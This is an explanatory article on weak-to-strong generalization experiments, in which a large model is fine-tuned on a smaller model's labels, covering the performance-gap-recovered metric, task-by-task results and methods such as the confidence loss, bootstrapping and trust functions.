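# Why weak-to-strong experiments recover only part of the performance gap

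## How weak-to-strong experiments work

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable AI model on the answers of a less capable one, including its errors, and then measure how much better the capable model performs than its teacher. A team at OpenAI introduced the design in December 2023. They wanted to use existing models to study how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem they expected to face with later models. In most of these experiments, the capable model outperforms its teacher but does worse than it would have if trained on correct answers. Researchers disagree about why it doesn't reach that level.

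### The problem and its stand-in

Developers turn a language model into an assistant largely by having people judge its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in 2023, a person reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This process depends on the person being able to tell a good reply from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a system that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Developers could still train the system on that person's judgments, but they would not know what it was learning from them.

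No model in 2023 was broadly more capable than the people training it, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the advanced system. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the post that accompanied the paper, summarized the question as whether small models can supervise large ones. People can already do the tasks, so the experimenters have the correct answers (the ground truth) and can measure exactly how well the large model performs. The experiments need no human labellers and can use any pair of models. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest.

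### Three training runs

Every model starts out pretrained, which means it has learned to predict text from a very large collection but has not yet been trained for the task at hand. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples of one task. One such task uses SciQ, a collection of school science questions. The model sees a question with a proposed answer and outputs whether the answer is right. The researchers split the training examples in half and carry out three fine-tuning runs.

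1. **The weak supervisor.** They fine-tune the small model on the first half, using ground truth. The small model then answers the second half, which it has never seen, and those answers become the weak labels. For the text tasks in the original study the labels were probabilities (say, 0.8 that the proposed answer is right).
2. **The strong student.** They fine-tune the large model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the ground truth. In the plainest version, naive fine-tuning, they add no further technique, and training just pushes the student's outputs towards the teacher's.
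3. **The strong ceiling.** They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on ground truth. Its performance stands for what Burns and colleagues called "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

The researchers score all three models against ground truth on a separate test set. They split the training data because a teacher can memorise the examples it trained on. If it labelled those same examples for the student, the labels would be more accurate than a fallible supervisor could supply. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, also set aside some data with only the teacher's labels and used it to decide when to stop training the student, so that ground truth could not influence the choice.

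The teacher's errors in this design come from a lack of ability, which makes them harder to deal with than random noise. If a teacher mislabeled 40% of questions at random, the right answer would still be the more common label among many similar questions, and a student could learn it by averaging. A small language model's errors instead cluster on particular kinds of question, such as those with misleading wording, where most of the labels may be wrong in the same direction and a student that averaged over them would learn the wrong answer.

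Burns and colleagues ran the three steps on 22 text classification datasets, on chess puzzles and on reward modelling. For chess, they gave the teacher 50,000 puzzles and the student another 50,000, and counted how often each model found the best first move. For reward modelling, they used human comparisons from ChatGPT's training and measured how often a model predicted which reply a person preferred. They did not go on to train an assistant with the resulting reward models. Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers shape AI systems, and it is also where naive fine-tuning recovered the least of the performance gap.

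### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1. Some papers report PGR as a percentage.

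The ratio can fall outside that range. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained students on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, with a teacher that scored 64.9%. With naive fine-tuning, the student scored 65.9%. Adding a loss term intended to make the student follow the labels less closely lowered its score to 62.2%, below the teacher's, for a PGR of about −0.11. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), where the student's training images differed from the teacher's, the student scored below the teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

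PGR is a ratio of two differences, and it is easy to misread, most obviously when the denominator is small. With a teacher at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, there are only two points to recover, so half a point of accuracy in the student moves PGR by 0.25. On many test sets, changing the random seed can shift accuracy by half a point or more. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports a similarly narrow gap on grade-school mathematics problems, with the teacher at 11.6% and the ceiling at 12.6%. On another dataset in the same paper, the teacher scored 89.4% and the ceiling 89.1%. The denominator is then negative, so a better student receives a lower PGR, and the paper rightly treats the metric as invalid there. EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which teacher, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong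 Researcher*, avoided the problem by choosing two models with a substantial gap between them.

The ceiling also comes from a single training run with one recipe, and a better recipe can raise it. If better training would raise the ceiling from 90% to 95%, the student at 75% has recovered 15 points out of 35 instead of 15 out of 30, and its PGR falls from 0.5 to about 0.43 although the student hasn't changed. Burns and colleagues ran into this in reward modelling. They gave the large model an additional round of ordinary text prediction on the conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred, and this improved both the student and the ceiling. They therefore measured the improved student against the improved ceiling, and PGR still rose. The gain would have looked larger against the old ceiling. A student can even score above its ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports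 the distance to the ceiling in percentage points, and its best method averaged 0.11 points above the ceiling when training and test data came from the same source.

PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how accurate the student is, and it is worth reading alongside the teacher, student and ceiling scores when a paper gives them. Lang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter student on SciQ with two different teachers, against a ceiling of 93.4%. With GPT-2 as the teacher, at 64.7%, the student reached 77.9%. With a larger teacher, at 83.8%, it reached 88.1%. The PGRs are 0.46 and 0.45, although the first student makes almost twice as many mistakes as the second. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) also found no meaningful pattern in how PGR varied from one teacher to the next.

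A high PGR does not show that the weak labels were worth using, because the correct labels used to train the teacher could have trained the strong model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, the outperforming ratio, which compares the student with a strong model trained only on the limited set of correct labels. When the ratio is below 1, using a teacher took extra computation and gave a worse result. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a simplified class of learners, a student can improve on the labels it trained on without beating the best single supervisor available or coming near what it would have achieved on clean labels.

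### Why a student can beat its teacher, and why it might not

The student trains only on the teacher's answers, so it is not obvious that PGR should ever be above zero. The usual explanation is elicitation, meaning that fine-tuning can draw out an ability the model already has. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish elicitation, which surfaces structure that was present in the model but not readily accessible, from teaching, which adds predictive structure that the model lacked. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should in some sense already represent whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The weak supervisor then only has to indicate which question the model should answer.

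Suppose a small model, the teacher, labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable by little more than counting positive words. It labels most reviews correctly but gets sarcastic ones wrong. A large model, the student, is then trained on these labels. It could learn to judge whether a review is favourable, a distinction it probably learned in pretraining, or it could learn to predict the teacher's label. Predicting the teacher's label fits the data better, but the student would have to learn how to do that from scratch. With limited training, it may learn to judge the reviews themselves because that is easier, and so get the sarcastic ones right. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the labels are stronger evidence for the teacher's rule of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

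Independent evidence supports the idea that fine-tuning can work by elicitation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few parameters seem unlikely to hold a new skill. However, Donoway and colleagues point out that elicitation and teaching can both raise scores from the same untrained performance, so a good PGR is compatible with either.

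The training objective rewards agreement with the teacher, including its mistakes, so a student that met the objective perfectly would reproduce the teacher and get a PGR of exactly zero. Burns and colleagues expected that outcome from naive fine-tuning with unlimited data. Any gain over the teacher therefore depends on something that keeps the student from fitting its labels too well. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the candidates from earlier theory: a student with greater capacity than its teacher, heavier regularisation (a penalty that discourages complicated fits), or stopping training before the student has learned the errors.

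Li and Cai show that the student's error can depend heavily on the kind of error the weak supervisor makes. In their mathematical model, the student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference comes entirely from whether the student can represent the supervisor's largest mistake.

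### Three explanations of the shortfall

When a student stops well short of its ceiling, researchers have offered three kinds of reason.

- **Immature methods:** the strong model has the ability, and current training techniques are simply bad at bringing it out.
- **A poor analogy:** the recovered share reflects peculiarities of small models supervising large ones, such as how easily a student can imitate its teacher or what it has already met in pretraining, and so it is a poor guide to what would happen with human supervisors.
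- **A real ceiling:** systematically wrong labels do not contain enough information to identify the right behaviour, so no method that works from them alone can recover everything.

If the methods are immature, it makes sense to look for better ones on the existing benchmarks, where PGR gives a quick score. If the experiments are a poor analogy for humans supervising stronger models, higher scores on those benchmarks mean little, and better benchmarks are needed first. Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having schoolchildren supervise a strong model. If weak supervision puts a real ceiling on performance, the supervision itself has to improve, through tools that help people judge difficult outputs or by obtaining correct answers for the most important cases. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives this last explanation some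 mathematical support, with a simplified model in which training on weak labels does not converge on the correct function.

The explanations are compatible. Better methods might raise recovery on some task from 0.2 to 0.7, the remaining 0.3 might be impossible to recover from those labels, and both figures might differ with human supervisors. Wen and colleagues used AI agents to search for training methods and reached 0.97 on a chat-preference benchmark where hand-tuned methods had reached 0.23, but they found no gain beyond noise when they tried one of the agents' methods on a production model. A single PGR, high or low, is not enough to distinguish between the explanations. Researchers also need to test whether the student copies its teacher's mistakes, whether it had already learned the task, and whether anyone can achieve and verify recovery without the right answers.

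## How much of the gap was recovered, task by task

Naive fine-tuning gave very different results on the three types of task in the original study by Burns and colleagues. Students recovered between a fifth and somewhat more than half of the gap on language tasks, between almost nothing and a little over 40% in chess, and about a tenth in reward modelling. Larger students recovered a larger share on the language tasks but a smaller share in chess. Results also vary across later studies in other domains.

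### The three original tasks

The weak supervisors were pretrained with between about a ten-millionth and a tenth of GPT-4's compute, and the largest student was GPT-4 itself. Burns and colleagues trained students for many pairings across this range to see how results changed as either model grew. The results date from 2023, and better methods have since improved some of them considerably.

The 22 language datasets cover subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions, balanced the answers so that guessing would score 50%, and reported the median across datasets. Even with very weak supervisors and far larger students, naive fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Recovery rose with the size of the supervisor and, more surprisingly,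 with the size of the student. A larger student has a higher ceiling, so it has to gain more points to recover the same share. If the supervisor scores 60%, a student that recovers half the gap needs 70% accuracy when its ceiling is 80%, and 75% when its ceiling is 90%.

In the chess task, the model is given the moves of a game so far and must give the best next move. The weak label is the supervisor's top-ranked move, without a probability. Students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, and their accuracy stayed about the same regardless of their size. Recovery could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew.

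Some of the chess students did worse than PGR suggests. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the large models could solve some puzzles before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on labels from much weaker supervisors, several students found fewer best moves than before. PGR does not show this decline because its formula leaves out the student's score before fine-tuning.

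In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when student and supervisor were fairly close in compute. Making the student larger did not help much. All the models had accuracies between roughly 60% and 72%, so there were never many percentage points to recover.

Burns and colleagues also trained differently on each task. They made two passes over the language data, stopping early when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked. They made five passes over the chess puzzles and one over the reward-modelling data, with no early stopping in either. These differences could explain some of the variation between tasks. They probably don't explain the poor reward-modelling result, because using the correct answers to choose the best stopping point raised PGR there by only about 5 percentage points.

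### Half the gap or a quarter of it

Burns and colleagues give two summary figures for the language tasks that seem to conflict. In their introduction, they write that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap when a "GPT-2-level" model supervises it. Later they give a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the GPT-2-level supervisor is not the smallest one. The study did not include GPT-2 itself, so "GPT-2-level" describes a level of ability, and Burns and colleagues do not say which supervisor they mean. Recovery rises with supervisor size, so a larger supervisor could recover half of the gap even if the smallest recovers a quarter.

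However, the paper reports nearly 80% recovery for both descriptions with the confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for holding to its own confident predictions. Both descriptions may therefore refer to the same pair of models, but the confidence loss could also even out the difference between supervisors. For the widest gap in the study, 25% is the safer number to quote because the paper names the pair of models and the statistic used.

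### Mathematics and general knowledge

A weak label for a multi-step mathematics problem can be a whole worked solution, which gives the student much more to copy than a yes-or-no label. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned large pretrained models on solutions written by a smaller chat model from the same family. They used about 7,000 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 6,000 from MATH, a harder set. The gap sizes below are calculated from the accuracies and PGRs they report.

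| Teacher and student | Test | Gap to recover (points) | PGR, naive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 5.6 | 7% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MATH | 9.4 | 36% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 27.3 | 51% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | MATH | 8.2 | 66% |

On GSM8K, the Llama student recovered 7% of the gap and the DeepSeek student recovered 51%, although the ratio of student size to teacher size was nearly the same in both families. The DeepSeek figure is much better supported, because that student beat its teacher by 14 points, while the Llama student gained only 0.4 points, or about five of the 1,319 test problems. The ceilings, which came from fine-tuning the large models on correct solutions, are also lower than what these models can do. Shi and colleagues got PGRs above 120% from some of the same students with a method that filters the weak labels.

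On general knowledge questions, measured recovery depends heavily on the starting score. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained students on five multiple-choice benchmarks, including SciQ. They were mainly testing a way to select reliable labels, but they also trained on randomly chosen weak labels, which amounts to naive fine-tuning. Their measure of recovery starts from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's. The last column of the table gives their results converted to PGR, using teacher scores of 43.1% for OLMo2 1B and 52.6% for Qwen3 0.6B.

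| Student | Untrained | Weak labels | Correct labels | Recovery from untrained student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 48% | 85% |
| OLMo2 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 12% | 83% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 76% | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 82% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 87% | 97% |

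The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student had a PGR of 83%, but it would have had a PGR of 81% without any fine-tuning, because it was already far better than its teacher. Training on weak labels added 0.9 points, compared with 7.4 for correct labels. Unlike those of Burns and colleagues, the teachers in this experiment were not fine-tuned on the tasks, which lowers the weak score and raises PGR further. In setups like this one, PGR is therefore a poor measure of what the weak labels contributed.

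Student size also had a different effect in each model family. With OLMo2, the larger student gained much less from the weak labels than the smaller one. With Qwen3, recovery from the untrained score stayed between 76% and 87% across an eightfold range of student sizes. The questions and training recipe were the same for both families, so the type of task cannot explain the difference. The OLMo2 teacher was less accurate than the Qwen3 teacher, which may be part of the reason.

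Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 students on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on problems and training reinforces its better attempts. An 8-billion-parameter student improved from 18.9% to 26.0% with a teacher that solved only 4.3% of the test problems, and to 27.4% with correct labels. It reached 27.2% with a teacher that solved 10.9%, and 26.8% with a teacher as accurate as the untrained student. Making the teacher about four times as accurate thus changed the student's score by less than a point, and much of the gain may come from the practice itself. The Llama result on GSM8K was very different, but the training method, test and models also differed, so it is hard to say which of them matters.

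### Vision, preferences and planning

Burns and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which scored 56.6%. The students were two networks that had learned from unlabelled images by a method called DINO. The experimenters trained only a simple classifier on top of each network's fixed features. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 58%. The larger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%. The larger student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of the gap because the ceiling rose more than the score did. A falling PGR therefore does not by itself mean that larger students perform worse, in vision or in chess.

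*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) repeats the test with AlexNet and the larger student, changing only the classifier, which it replaces with a weighted combination of 100 classifiers. Accuracy was higher than 64.2%, so at least part of the shortfall in the original vision result came from how the classifier was trained.

For preference learning, newer reward-modelling experiments report higher PGRs than the 10% from 2023. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* covers three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, using a Llama teacher with 1 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. When the test questions came from the training dataset, naive fine-tuning gave PGRs between 32% and 146%. The gaps were only about 2 to 5 points wide, however, so these high percentages correspond to gains of just 1.0 to 4.9 points. Meta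 had also trained these Llama models to follow instructions, whereas Burns and colleagues started from models with pretraining only.

The Qwen3 pair in the same experiments gave PGRs from −89% to about 1,000%. The highest figure comes from a student that beat its teacher by 0.8 points when the whole gap was less than 0.1 points. On three of the six datasets, the student scored below its teacher. These ratios are too unstable to compare with the earlier 10%, so the distances in points are more useful. On average, naive students finished 1.0 point below the ceiling on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on others. Only 1.2 of those 6.4 points were due to the weak labels, and the rest would have been lost with correct labels too.

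There is less evidence on planning. The tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) require a model to take a series of actions in a simulated environment to earn a reward. Students that learned from a weaker model's recorded attempts consistently did better than that model and recovered up to 39.4% of "the ceiling model's performance". This could mean a share of the gap or a share of the score, so the figure should not be compared with PGRs. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, a student also outscored one of the ceiling models, so that ceiling was not a firm upper limit.

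### What an explanation has to account for

Across these domains, a naively trained student usually beats its teacher. Where the gap is wide enough to measure, the student usually falls short of the same model trained on correct answers. The exceptions are mostly cases with very small gaps or a poorly trained ceiling. Few other findings hold across studies. PGRs in mathematics ranged from 7% to 66% within a single paper. A better supervisor helped on the original language and chess tasks but made almost no difference to the Qwen3 students in competition mathematics.

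The student's size is also a crude measure of what it learned in pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of saved versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models from different points in pretraining. Students from early in pretraining failed to outperform their supervisors. Later ones succeeded, after a fairly abrupt transition that correlated with how clearly the model's internal activations separated the relevant concepts. Burns and colleagues measured their models by total pretraining compute, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training, so their trends cannot separate the effects of the two.

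The opposite trends on language and chess are the hardest part to explain. All students of a given supervisor train on the same labels, so if the information in those labels were the only limit on recovery, larger students should not recover a larger share of the gap, yet on the language tasks they did. If crude training methods are the cause, we still need to explain why the same kind of fine-tuning works fairly well on language tasks but recovers only a tenth of the gap in reward modelling. If the cause is a peculiarity of the experimental setup, such as earlier exposure to the test material, it has to help large students on language questions and hurt them in chess, even though the models had seen both kinds of material in pretraining.

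## The view that the training methods are immature

Naive fine-tuning is a crude way to draw out what the student knows, because it trains the student to reproduce its supervisor's answers, errors included. If another method gets much better results from the same student and the same weak labels, the low PGR from naive fine-tuning was largely due to the method. Burns and colleagues supported this view with three simple techniques that each raised PGR substantially on one of their tasks. No technique worked on every task, and they offered all three as proofs of concept. Researchers have since reported recovering nearly the whole gap on some benchmarks, using both methods designed by people and methods that AI agents found by automated search.

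Some of the newer methods use correct answers from a related task as well as the weak labels, so they are not a pure test of what weak supervision can do.

### The confidence loss

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy (CE), a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from a target. In naive fine-tuning, the target is the weak label. The confidence loss mixes the weak label with the student's own current answer:

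loss = CE(f, (1 − α) · w + α · h)

Here f is the student's probability that the proposed answer is right, and w is the weak label. The hardened prediction, h, is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts, and α = 0 gives naive fine-tuning. The loss can also be written as (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h), where the second term rewards confidence in the student's own answer.

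Suppose the supervisor gives a proposed answer a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.7. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.2, and so towards changing its answer. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, the student's hardened prediction is 1 and the target becomes 0.6, which is still on the student's side of 0.5. At these settings, the target is on the student's side in every disagreement unless the supervisor is completely certain.

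EleutherAI set the threshold at the median of the student's last 32 predictions, so that about half of the hardened predictions are 1 and the rest are 0. On balanced datasets, this should keep the student from drifting towards giving the same answer to every question.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student recovered almost the entire gap. This is the best evidence in the original study for the immature-methods view, because the labels, models and ceiling stayed the same and the method used no correct answers in training. Burns and colleagues also chose their settings using smaller models and only eight of the 22 datasets, so they did not tune the method to GPT-4.

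The confidence loss did not help everywhere. Small students did slightly worse with it than with naive fine-tuning. It also had little effect or hurt performance when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models scored worse even with correct labels. This is roughly what one would expect from the formula, because the loss reinforces whatever the student already predicts. It can only help if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree.

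### Smaller steps and unlabelled data

Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in ability with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which trains on those labels and then labels data for the next model up. Alignment researchers had proposed the idea for superhuman systems. People would align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align a more capable one. Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess, with two models between the supervisor and the final student.

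Chess was a natural test for bootstrapping because PGR there had fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off, and the largest students gained the most. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. A wider gap had not lowered PGR on those tasks, so there was less room for smaller steps to improve it.

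For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues tried generative fine-tuning. Before training the model on the weak labels, they gave it extra training in predicting the text of unlabelled ChatGPT conversations. They wanted to make the relevant concepts more salient, meaning more readily available inside the model. In earlier research, a model trained to predict the text of online reviews had developed a clear internal representation of sentiment without any sentiment labels.

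Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. This is a large improvement relative to naive fine-tuning, which had usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. PGR reached 30–40% only when the researchers also used the correct answers to decide when to stop training, which they could not do in a real application.

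The unlabelled data may have helped in a way that would not carry over to superhuman models. Some of the replies in the data came from people or stronger models, so the student saw examples of better behaviour than its weak supervisor could produce. Burns and colleagues suggested collecting replies only from weaker models, but left that for later work.

### Choosing which labels to use

A student can train on only some of the weak labels. Lang and colleagues compare a student's answers on ARC, a set of school science questions, with the correct ones, then train it to predict whether it will answer a given question correctly. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer when the predicted probability that it is correct is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, after a smoothing step that shifts the label slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

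The table gives PGR for a 14-billion-parameter student, with the size of each gap in percentage points of accuracy.

| Teacher | Dataset | Gap | Naive fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 28.7 | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 25.0 | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 22.6 | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen 1.8B | SciQ | 9.6 | 45% | 59% | 71% |
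| Qwen 1.8B | BoolQ | 11.0 | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen 1.8B | CosmosQA | 10.6 | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The selective method beat both alternatives in all six cases, but it never came close to recovering the full performance gap. With the Qwen teacher, it improved accuracy over naive fine-tuning by about 2.5 points on each dataset.

Lang and colleagues also ran each part of the method separately with the Qwen teacher. Smoothing the labels without using the ARC answers raised PGR from 45% to 63% on SciQ and from 18% to 31% on BoolQ, but made no difference on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension dataset. Training the student to predict its own correctness from the ARC answers, while still training it on every weak label, raised PGR to 64% on SciQ, 33% on BoolQ and 30% on CosmosQA. Some of the full method's gain therefore seems to come simply from extra training on a related task with correct answers.

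How well the student predicted its own correctness also depended on the task. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the student gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is chance. After training on ARC, the student's AUC was 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on grade-school mathematics, where its predictions were no better than chance.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead look for signs of reliability in the teacher. Their trust function is a small neural network that estimates whether a weak label is correct, and they use it in four steps.

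1. The teacher answers questions from a source dataset with known answers. The researchers record the teacher's internal activations at the end of each answer, and whether the answer was correct.
2. They train the trust function to predict correctness from those activations.
3. The teacher labels the target dataset, and the trust function scores each label.
4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

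They call the result "near-lossless", meaning no statistically significant difference from a student trained on the same number of correct labels. On general knowledge, this was true in five of eight cases. In the other three, students with trusted labels did significantly better than those with correct labels once and significantly worse twice. All eight differences were under one percentage point.

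The table compares trusted labels with randomly chosen ones for the largest student in each series. The PGRs are again calculated from the reported scores.

| Task | Teacher and student | Teacher | Random labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels | PGR, random | PGR, trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 43.1 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 83% | 99% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 97% | 100% |
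| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 4.3 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 94% | 97% |
| MATH | Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 | −7% | 92% |
| Chess | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 38% | 50% |
| Chess | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 95% | 113% |

The MATH result is the most favourable to the view that the training methods are immature. The Llama student finished slightly below its teacher when trained on randomly chosen labels, but recovered nearly the whole gap when the trust function chose the labels. The models and the pool of training problems were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the choice of labels.

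The other successes are less impressive. On general knowledge and competition mathematics, the Qwen3 students trained on random labels were close to the ceiling, so there was little left to recover. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student gained 6.2 points on general knowledge, but about four fifths of that came from OpenBookQA, one of the five benchmarks, where random labels had made the student much worse than before training.

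The trust functions were also surprisingly accurate on some of the general knowledge labels. Their AUC was above 0.99 on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, but between 0.69 and 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. Trust functions trained on each benchmark's own answers had an average AUC of only 0.82. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the size of their source dataset, about 100,000 labelled questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

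Overlap between the datasets could be another reason. The auxiliary training set distributed with MMLU is about that size and includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If this was the source dataset, the trust functions would have been trained on correct answers to some of the questions they later evaluated. The results on SciQ and SocialIQA are safer evidence, and trusted labels still beat random ones in all 16 comparisons on those datasets, by 0.2 to 2.5 points.

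In chess, the OLMo2 student recovered only half of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report 76% for this student because they measure from an untrained score of zero. Untrained models often failed to write a valid move, so the 76% also includes gains from learning the format.

The Qwen3 chess student did better with trusted labels than with correct ones, mostly because it trained on different puzzles. The trust function tended to keep easier ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the student scored 43.6%, compared with 39.9% when it trained on the usual set with correct moves. The 39.9% ceiling used in this experiment was therefore too low.

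Trust functions also made bootstrapping much more effective. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a chain of Qwen3 models on chess, in which each student became the teacher of the next. The chain raised the final student's score from 44.1% to 48.2% with trusted labels, but only from 38.1% to 39.1% with random labels.

All of this requires correct answers for a similar kind of task. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on general knowledge questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that this requirement is realistic because labels are often plentiful for well-studied tasks and scarce for new ones. In competition mathematics, they trained the trust function on easier problems, but only 69% of the labels it then selected from the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher were correct.

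Because these results depend on correct answers, it is harder to say which explanation they support. The strong model may already have had the ability but been kept from showing it by bad labels, as the immature-methods view predicts. But the weak labels may also have lacked necessary information that the source dataset then supplied, which would fit the view that weak supervision has a real limit.

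### Weak models as critics

A weak model may be able to point out a problem in an answer that it could not have produced itself. For this reason, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak model as a critic. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. In a first test without any training, the strong model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

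It is unclear how much of the IFEval gain came from the criticism, because Jin and colleagues did not test a strong model that revised its answers without a critic. They did test bad critiques, chosen where possible because they had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. With 16 attempts at each IFEval prompt, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of prompts without revision, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with bad ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a chance to revise. On GPQA Diamond, bad critiques removed the gain completely, so the content of the criticism mattered more there.

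Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a useful critique. In each round, the strong model wrote eight answers to every question and revised each one using the weak model's comments. The researchers kept a critique only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. They then used distillation to train the strong model, without the critique, to match the word-by-word probabilities it produced with the critique, so the finished model does not need a critic.

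At its best checkpoint, the trained model scored 68.7% on IFEval, up from 61.6%. On a set of 121 GPQA questions it scored 42.7%, up from 38.2%, but its GPQA score had fallen to 39.3% by the last round of training. Choosing the best checkpoint on the same questions used for the final score tends to exaggerate the gain.

Jin and colleagues do not report a ceiling, so one cannot calculate a PGR from their results. They also do not compare their method with training on the weak model's answers. The method requires knowing whether each revised answer is correct, and with that information one could train the strong model directly. The experiment shows that weak criticism can help in training, but it is not evidence about how much a student can recover from weak supervision alone.

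### EleutherAI's negative results

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where the scores left room for a comparison. The researchers then tried several ways to widen its lead that did not require correct answers, but none worked reliably.

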